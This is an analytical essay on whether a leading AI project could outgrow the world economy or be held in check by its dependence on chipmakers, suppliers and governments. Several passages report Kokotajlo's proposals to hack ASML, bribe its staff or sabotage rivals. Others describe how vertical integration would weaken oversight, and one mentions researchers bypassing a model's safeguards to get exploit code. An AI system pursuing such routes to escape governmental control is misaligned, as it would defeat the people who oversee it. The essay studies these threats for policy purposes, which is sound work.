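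Some knowledge comes only from production. A supplier that serves the whole world sees more failures than one customer would, and it can also use AI to learn from them. Other inputs depend on ownership, and a project does not gain a germanium refinery or the land for a power plant by building a brilliant model.

Even a project that could do everything better than its suppliers would have reason to buy from them. Chips used to design lenses cannot do AI research at the same time, and research is probably where the project's lead is largest. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo made the same point about trade between countries. Yudkowsky objected that the trouble of dealing with slow, unreliable humans could outweigh the gain. His objection is more plausible for hiring people to think than for buying a finished machine, which requires little explanation between buyer and seller.

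These arguments show that going it alone is expensive, but Hanson needs to show that it would keep a project from outgrowing the rest of the economy. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a project with a big enough head start could waste a great deal and still pull away. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* begins with this kind of accelerating growth in a simplified world where countries neither trade nor pick up one another's technology. Hanson argues that the real world will be different because customers, competitors and suppliers share in any gain. Early in the 2008 debate, he listed interdependence among the things that keep competitors close together, because when firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. How much a supplier could take would depend on how easily the customer could replace it. ASML could charge a desperate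 customer far more for a lithography machine, while a server assembler that tried the same would lose the order to a rival.

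## The case that a project could trade its way to independence

Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that a leading project would need other companies at first, but thinks it could pay them until its own machines could replace them. He made this case in 2025 while arguing with Tom Davidson, who wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* for Forethought. In his scenario, the project sells things that superintelligent AI is good at producing, such as software, films, drugs and consulting. It spends the income on raw materials and labor, which it uses to build robots and other industrial machines of its own design. Those machines build more machines, and once they can sustain and expand themselves, the project no longer needs to sell anything and the cash its suppliers collected is worth very little.

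The early stages would still need human labor. According to a summary of one of Kokotajlo's interviews, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, AI might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones.

Kokotajlo thought that China, or maybe even Israel, could outgrow the world this way with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or embargoed it. He reasoned in 2019 that six months at 100 times the normal pace would be worth 50 years. But he dropped a version of the Israeli example in which the United States had more than ten times as much compute, because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. He also thought a company might manage it, even without close government cooperation.

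### How a country could pull away

Davidson's first argument is about growth. National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn output into more workers, which would produce more output, and growth would accelerate. Most economists do not expect this, as Davidson acknowledges. He illustrates it with the equation

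output at time t = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is 50 percent larger grows 50 percent faster. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown 2.5-fold and the leader's share is 86 percent. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, the others have not quite tripled, and its share is 98 percent.

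Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson thinks AI might raise a country's share that far. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and Forethought calculates that a similar eightfold gain on the rest of the world would give the United States about 72 percent of world output and China two thirds. Britain's rise took four centuries, though, and its share never came close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

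No country makes everything it needs, so ending trade would hurt. Davidson imagines that output falls to a third everywhere, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. But if a leader with a 60 percent share lost two thirds of its output while the others lost one third of theirs, its share would drop to 43 percent. A leader that had to reinvent EUV lithography could easily lose more than the others. Davidson thinks it more likely that a leader would withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

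He gives more weight to the objection that technology would spread. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services wherever there are factories and workers. Their AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in local factories. German firms could then study the robots, and the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that made American companies richer.

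Kokotajlo answered that human engineers would work at human speed, so their copies of the robots would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson had assumed that the Germans would have good AI too. But he estimated that in a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lag would leave them with about a millionth of the leader's effective compute. He conceded that copying might then be too slow. Germany could still catch up if software progress ran out while the industrial explosion had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the useful machinery by then.

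Davidson's second argument is that a country could claim resources nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. But claiming these resources might not create a lead, since a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of them.

### Why a company has a harder task

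A company starts far below half of world output, so it cannot credibly threaten to stop trading. If a country in that position stopped trading, its share would shrink toward zero, and Forethought expects the country's trading partners to settle on terms that keep everyone's share about the same. Even the United States has not gained a majority of world output after a century of trade.

Davidson still finds it "surprisingly plausible" that one company could do it, though unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might prolong by buying up most of the world's compute, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking work. Before another developer caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined.

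Davidson puts the world's capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Nobody could buy half of that in a few months, so the company's machines would have to multiply. If it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months, they would need to double every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. The table extends his calculation and assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow:

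| Time before a rival catches up | Doubling time needed, starting from $1 trillion | Starting from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21 days | 17 days |
| 9 months | 32 days | 26 days |
| 1 year | 42 days | 34 days |
| 3 years | 127 days | 103 days |

A longer monopoly helps much more than a bigger budget, since starting with four times as much capital saves only two doublings. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output about once a year, and Davidson's figure for capital just after AI can do all human work was similar. At that pace the company would need almost nine years.

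Davidson later decided that he had assumed the company would need fast-multiplying machines too early. It needs them only by the time its software explosion ends, when its AI would be much better and it would have had longer to experiment with robots. He then thought the most plausible route involved a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that initially doubled every month. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion of capital after six months. To reach $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to take about 13 percent less time than the one before. Davidson still thought the company would probably not succeed, but he was less confident. Kokotajlo would measure capital by how useful it is for further growth, which could lower the target considerably.

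A company has an advantage over a country in that it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government has to restrain many firms that each want the revenue. But governments would have strong security reasons to stop a company from amassing so much industry. The company's backers could also hinder it. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* points out that when OpenAI tried to rely less on Microsoft by building its own data centers, it needed SoftBank's money, Oracle's servers and TSMC's chips.

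### The argument about ASML

Davidson and Kokotajlo considered how the plan would work if OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, were a customer of ASML. OpenBrain has superintelligent AI and ASML knows how to build EUV machines, so together they could make much better ones. Davidson was unsure which company would get the profits, because ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the second-place developer instead. If OpenBrain went ahead without ASML, its rival could work with ASML and partly catch up. Suppliers with this much leverage might take so large a share of the gains that OpenBrain would not outgrow the rest of the world.

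Kokotajlo did not think this fundamentally changed the situation. He argued that OpenBrain could hack ASML and steal its data, buy the company in a hostile takeover, or bribe employees, and perhaps the board, to switch sides. It could also offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to work for it instead, and he bet that it could then build its own machines in less than six months. He considered ASML about the hardest case, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have more sellers, who would find it difficult to hold out together.

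Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases but thought many other chip suppliers were in a position like TSMC's. He doubted that hacking would work, because such companies already expect it and keep knowledge on offline computers and in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would mean a delay of many months, since ASML built its factories from years of those suppliers' output. Paying more would not immediately remove that delay. OpenBrain could outbid ASML for Zeiss's optics, for example, but it could not buy more than Zeiss was able to make.

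They also disagreed about what a supplier could do with its earnings. Davidson thought that suppliers and governments could spend the money on AI and new machines. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain would keep its best technology and refuse to sell anything that might create a competitor. If he is right, a far-sighted supplier should ask for part ownership or a share of the new machines instead of cash.

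Davidson ended with the points that he thought would decide the matter:

- how far the software explosion goes
- how fast industry can grow as the software explosion ends
- how long OpenBrain remains the only developer with superintelligent AI
- whether OpenBrain can take nearly all the gains from trade with companies whose skills and machines it needs

Kokotajlo had independently said that when rivals would get access to similar AI was a crux. Davidson thought sabotage was Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because ASML could not wait for a second customer if OpenBrain used sabotage to delay one for years.

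### What the supplier could charge

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second customer matters. Suppose a deal between OpenBrain and ASML would earn $10 billion a month in extra profit, and OpenBrain would need 24 months to build equivalent machines by itself. The deal is then worth $240 billion. If no rival ever appears, neither side gets any of this profit without the other, and an even split gives ASML $120 billion.

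Now suppose an equally capable rival will arrive in six months. The two developers would then bid against each other, and ASML could collect almost all of the remaining 18 months' profit, or $180 billion, so it will not accept less than that today. Dealing now adds another $60 billion, and if the two sides split that evenly, ASML gets $210 billion, or 87.5 percent of the total.

| Rival arrives | ASML's share if OpenBrain needs 24 months to replace it | ASML's share if OpenBrain needs 12 months |
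|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | $210 billion of $240 billion | $90 billion of $120 billion |
| In 12 months | $180 billion of $240 billion | $60 billion of $120 billion |
| Never | $120 billion of $240 billion | $60 billion of $120 billion |

Kokotajlo's proposals would change different parts of this example. Sabotaging rivals would move OpenBrain down the table, and hiring ASML's suppliers would move it to the right. Superhuman persuasion would make the split less even. Shareholders who understood ASML's position would demand a price that reflected it, which limits how much a takeover would help.

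The example overstates ASML's bargaining position in one way, since a rival six months behind would probably have worse AI. If a deal with the rival were worth only half as much per month, waiting would be worth $90 billion and ASML's share would fall to $165 billion. But OpenBrain would also need other suppliers. If three suppliers were each indispensable and nobody had an alternative, an equal split would leave OpenBrain with a quarter of the profit.

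### RAND's model of lasting leads

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when an early AI lead lasts. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, its advantages can fade as the follower catches up, or they can reinforce one another. Better AI spreads more widely, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware, much as in Kokotajlo's plan.

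Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the blocs returned toward parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was technically unstable, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The share of simulations that reached the 100-fold gap was 39 to 46 percent with a three-month head start, depending on how quickly investment responded, and 58 to 62 percent with a two-year head start.

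These percentages depend heavily on Sytsma's ranges. In 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality directly fed its own growth, as in a software explosion. Sytsma's range for this effect made it positive in about five eighths of all simulations. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without it, only 82, or about 5 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Even with the effect, reaching that gap took about ten years on average, far longer than Kokotajlo's plan allows.

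The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that blocs can deploy it reliably. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more cautious about whether such AI would translate into national power, because the AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

Sytsma leaves out both market power and trade in goods between the blocs, so the model contains no equivalent of ASML. But its equations suggest how a powerful supplier could matter. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, a lead can grow without a software explosion if

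learning × reinvestment > technology fade × (hardware fade − reinvestment)

Learning is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and reinvestment is how strongly extra income adds hardware. The fade rates are how quickly each lead would shrink on its own. Suppose learning is 0.5 and both fade rates are 0.2, which are within Sytsma's ranges. If reinvestment is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. If suppliers doubled their prices, each dollar would buy half as much hardware, and reinvestment would fall to 0.05. The left side would then be 0.025 and the right side 0.03, so the lead would shrink.

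Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of controls on the leader's compute and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of cases without a software explosion, but only 6 percent of cases with one.

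## The case that dependence keeps a project answerable to governments

In Sytsma's simulations, a bloc that had fallen behind used controls on chips and supply chains to hold back the leader. Governments could apply similar controls to a single company, including one in their own country. People who take this view think a leading project's dependence is worth protecting, because a company with far better AI than anyone else might outspend its critics and ignore public opinion but would still need chips, electricity and legal permission from people who could refuse.

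### Why regulators look at chips

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and 17 other researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for it. They argue that governments can detect, withhold and count compute more easily than anything else that goes into AI.

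Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, which is hard to hide. A chip can be in only one place, so a government can keep it from someone, whereas anyone who gets hold of an algorithm can copy it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. And since only a few firms make them, a government has only a few companies to watch or persuade. Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs, and against the finished model:

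| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, and the column for algorithms poses a problem for the argument. A software-only intelligence explosion would depend on better algorithms, which are hard to detect or withhold. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach and advise governments to review regularly what they control. Tech Policy Press calls a compute threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can stay just under it or improve a model afterwards with little extra compute.

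Still, Sastry and colleagues think rules about how companies use finished models would be too weak without rules about how they develop them. A model could do serious harm inside the company that made it before any release, for instance by gaining access to private code or its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). A project that automates its research would be running its best models internally before release.

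The measures they describe include an international registry of chips, reports from cloud companies about large training runs, limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and multiparty control, in which a risky training run could start only if several parties agreed. In 2024, some of these measures were in pilot projects and others still needed basic research. The 19 researchers also disagreed about which measures would be desirable.

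### How control of a hub becomes power

Compute governance assumes that a government can turn a supplier's position into power over the supplier's customers. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) described how this works in other industries. They reject the idea that global trade spreads power widely, because many networks grow unevenly and leave a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state can exploit a hub if the state has effective legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can use that authority.

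The state can then watch what passes through the hub (which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

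Chipmaking has produced hubs because, as Stigler argued, a specialist can spread its fixed costs over many customers. The Netherlands has authority over ASML and has kept it from shipping EUV machines to China. The United States also has some authority over ASML, because the company's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego and American export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. A government that saw TSMC's order book would also learn which developers were about to get a lot more compute.

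But a customer that gets cut off has a strong incentive to find another supplier. China is building its own chip industry partly for this reason, and each success there makes cutting off its supply less effective.

### The instruments

Governments have several ways to use a project's dependence. The table gives the main American ones, since most of the leading developers are American.

| Instrument | Main legal basis | Who holds it | Speed |
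|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Immediate by letter, months by rule |
| Orders to producers and seizure of plants | Defense Production Act of 1950; Military Selective Service Act | President | Days or weeks |
| Permits for data centers and power plants | Clean Air Act, state utility laws, local zoning | Mostly state and local agencies | Months or years |
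| Conditions on cloud providers | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | 90 days for existing services |
| Chip location checks | Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025 | Congress, or the chip seller | Seconds per check, once chips support it |

Export controls have the longest record. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. A new rule usually takes months, but BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. Nvidia received such a letter in 2025 about its exports to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letter stopped sales of the H20 chip in April, and by July the administration had said it would let them resume. Chip controls can therefore restrict new shipments very quickly,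 but a government may trade them away just as quickly.

Export controls have clearly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, but by Goujon and colleagues' count, those developers are no more than fourteen months behind. The controls also don't directly affect an American project that keeps its chips at home, since those chips aren't exported.

Within the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue and decide who gets scarce materials. In 2020, Donald Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. A president could in principle use it to send Nvidia's chips to one developer instead of another, though it would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In 2023, Joe Biden issued an order under a different part of the act that made developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it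 in January 2025. These powers, like most of the act, expire unless Congress renews them.

Taking over a plant is harder. The Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 because Congress had not authorized it, and Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order. No president is known to have used either law to take an AI developer's chips.

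Permits can stop a project from expanding, and local voters have rejected many new data centers. But permits are a poor way to supervise AI. An agency that decides on air pollution or land use would struggle to defend denying a permit over distrust of the tenant's models. Enforcement can also lag behind construction. The AI developer xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024 but didn't get a county permit for 15 of them until July 2025. That month, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers.

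A Chinese developer that cannot import chips can rent them from a cloud provider in another country, and BIS issued a rule to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19, 2026 if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is very small by the standards of leading developers. Data centers linked into one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

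Data centers that already provide this much compute to such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily send inspectors into a building in Malaysia, but the building's owner will want next year's chips, and BIS can threaten to withhold them. The argument from dependence relies on this kind of leverage, which would be weak against an owner who needed no more chips. The rule doesn't restrict American developers that rent from American cloud companies.

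Location checks would make all of these controls on chips easier to enforce. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which replies using a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look closer. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away.

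Nvidia developed location-checking software in 2025 and made it optional for customers. That same year, members of Congress proposed making location checks mandatory for exported chips. The checks would help a government count a project's chips but would not show what the chips were doing. A project that kept all its chips at declared addresses would pass regardless of how it used them.

### When a state controls the materials

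China has used the same kind of power against countries that need its minerals. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for each export of seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Some carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. By July the United States had dropped new restrictions on selling chip design software to China, as part of a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

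In October 2025, China added five more elements to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to longstanding US controls on semiconductors. After talks with Washington, China suspended the October controls for a year. On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by two months. The April licenses remain in force.

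China has a separate ban on exporting gallium, antimony and germanium (used in optical fiber) to the United States. It has suspended the ban until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but still prohibits sales to American military users.

These controls changed the policy of a much larger economy within three months, which is strong evidence that a supplier of essential materials can get its way. They are weaker evidence that anyone would use such power to make AI safer, because China sought trade concessions, and got some. An American AI project that depends on Chinese materials is in this sense partly answerable to Beijing, but most supporters of compute governance probably want a different kind of accountability.

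### The June 2026 order

The most direct test so far concerned access to AI models rather than chips or materials. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

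The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the problem minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including several much weaker ones.

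The legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That regulation names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that it thought the existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

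The two sides settled before any court ruled. On June 26 the department exempted some American organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute for government research.

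Other developers seem to have adjusted their behavior in response. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It released the model more widely after the administration approved this in July. A June 2 executive order had promised a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

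Supporters of the dependence argument find the speed of the June order encouraging. It took a leading developer's best models off the market in one evening, while a chip embargo takes months or years to affect what a developer can do. The order also led to promises about future models. Governments might get similar results by physical means, such as cutting off electricity, but they would have to shut down everything else in the building as well.

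The order was weak because it restricted only foreigners' use of the models. Nothing in its published terms stopped Anthropic's American employees from running the same models for research. A project that sold little abroad and employed mainly Americans could have obeyed the order and carried on with a software explosion. Orders like this also fail once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They are also hard to sustain when other companies offer something similar, which *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) gives as a reason for the order's quick reversal.

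The order also worked because Anthropic obeyed it, whereas withholding chips would not have required the company's cooperation. But defiance was probably unattractive because Anthropic relied on companies such as Amazon and Google for data centers, and these companies have government contracts and would be unlikely to help it break the law. If Anthropic owned its data centers and power plants, officials would have had to enforce the order against Anthropic itself. Vertical integration could therefore weaken legal controls as well as physical ones, even if the project still bought all its chips from Nvidia.

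### Whether a government would restrain its own leading lab

A government that can restrain a project may prefer to help it. American officials want the United States to lead in AI, and most of their controls hold back China. The November rule requires new licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Controls like these could make it more likely that one project outgrows everyone else, because they slow the leader's competitors.

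A related worry is that a president could use a project's dependence to favor one American company over another, and so pick the leading project. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that, according to the R Street Institute, it had never given an American company. At the time of the June order, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could block one company's model and approve a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested.

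Supporters can reply that the government restrained leading American developers in 2026 despite the competition with China, stopping Anthropic's best models and delaying OpenAI's. This fairly answers the claim that a government would never hold back its own companies. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about favoritism, because the request to OpenAI was much gentler and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

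A supply chain spread across several countries offers more protection. Even with Washington's full support, a project would still need machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea and chips from Taiwan. Those governments do not share the American interest in an American monopoly. They could demand inspections or a share of the benefits in exchange for further deliveries, much as Davidson thought ASML could. But they also rely on the United States for military protection and for parts of their own chip industries, so they might not dare to withhold them. Their leverage also applies mainly to a project's expansion, so it may come too late if most of the progress happens in software.

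Clearer law could address some of the remaining problems. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) takes a similar position, supporting a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that compute governance could concentrate power, and recommended procedural safeguards for every control. But courts and legislatures work slowly. Even the June order, which affected only two models, ended before a judge had ruled on it.

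## Whether research slows when computing power is fixed

AI research needs chips for experiments, because researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it. A developer with millions of automated researchers could plan its experiments better and waste less computing time, but after that the researchers would mostly be waiting for results. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last. On this view, progress on a fixed stock of chips would soon slow, and a supplier could delay the project by withholding new ones.

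Experiments already use most research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, with the other 90 percent going into experiments. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which AI agents looked for ways to improve models after their main training. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which 9 percent went to running the agents. The agents spent 3.6 percent of their time reasoning, so thinking faster would have saved little time unless it also led them to choose better experiments.

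### What unlimited labor could add

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research and L is research labor, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the start: 1 percent more compute makes progress α percent faster.

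The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, meaning ρ is negative, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace of progress.

Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5. If compute stays at 1, the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^−0.2)^−5, where Y is the pace of software progress relative to today and L is the amount of labor relative to today. With a thousand times as much labor, L^−0.2 is about 0.25 and progress is about 10 times as fast as today. As labor grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^−5, so in this example progress can't be more than 32 times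 as fast as today, however many AI researchers are added.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. This table keeps α at 0.5 and compute at 1:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
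| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Labor could plausibly grow this much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI at the level of human experts takes about as much compute to run as today's models. For a company with 2,000 human researchers (an invented figure), that would be 1,000 to 100,000 times as much labor.

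Epoch AI researchers had argued for a ρ of about −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. They concluded that a software-only explosion would stop before improving efficiency tenfold. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100.

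The ceiling also depends on α, which in this formula can reasonably be estimated as compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is about two thirds at a leading lab. Raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

Fixed compute could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that at ρ = 0, a compute share of two thirds would cut the returns to research (Eth and Davidson's r) to a third of their value. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would then be below 1, so progress would not keep accelerating.

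### Evidence from four AI labs

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the labs' own spending. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers.

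Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, a lab would use four times as much compute per researcher, so it would spend a larger share of its budget on compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only about 40 percent more per researcher, and compute's share of the budget would shrink.

Compute got much cheaper, and the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, so Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is high, at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the data. By this estimate, labor is a good substitute for compute.

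Their second estimate uses the number of large experiments instead of the amount of compute. A method that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, so researchers might need to run experiments close in size to the leading models. Whitfill and Wu count these experiments by dividing a lab's research compute by the compute it uses for training. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they had no good substitute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value an elasticity can take. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

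Both estimates use the same spending history, so they differ because of what they assume researchers need from their chips. Accounting for the size of the leading models changed the result, which should not have happened if only the amount of compute mattered. This is a reason to doubt the first estimate.

The data behind the second estimate are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which partly explains why the fit is nearly perfect.

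Many of the wages are guesses from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the result as similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 makes compute and labor weak complements. In Davidson's example, that elasticity would put the ceiling at around 300.

An estimate that circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 was an earlier version of the same analysis, so it is not independent support. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which has Whitfill and Wu among its nine authors, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. That seems right, because twenty-seven observations from four companies that were all growing quickly can't separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed in AI during those years.

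### Better researchers instead of more chips

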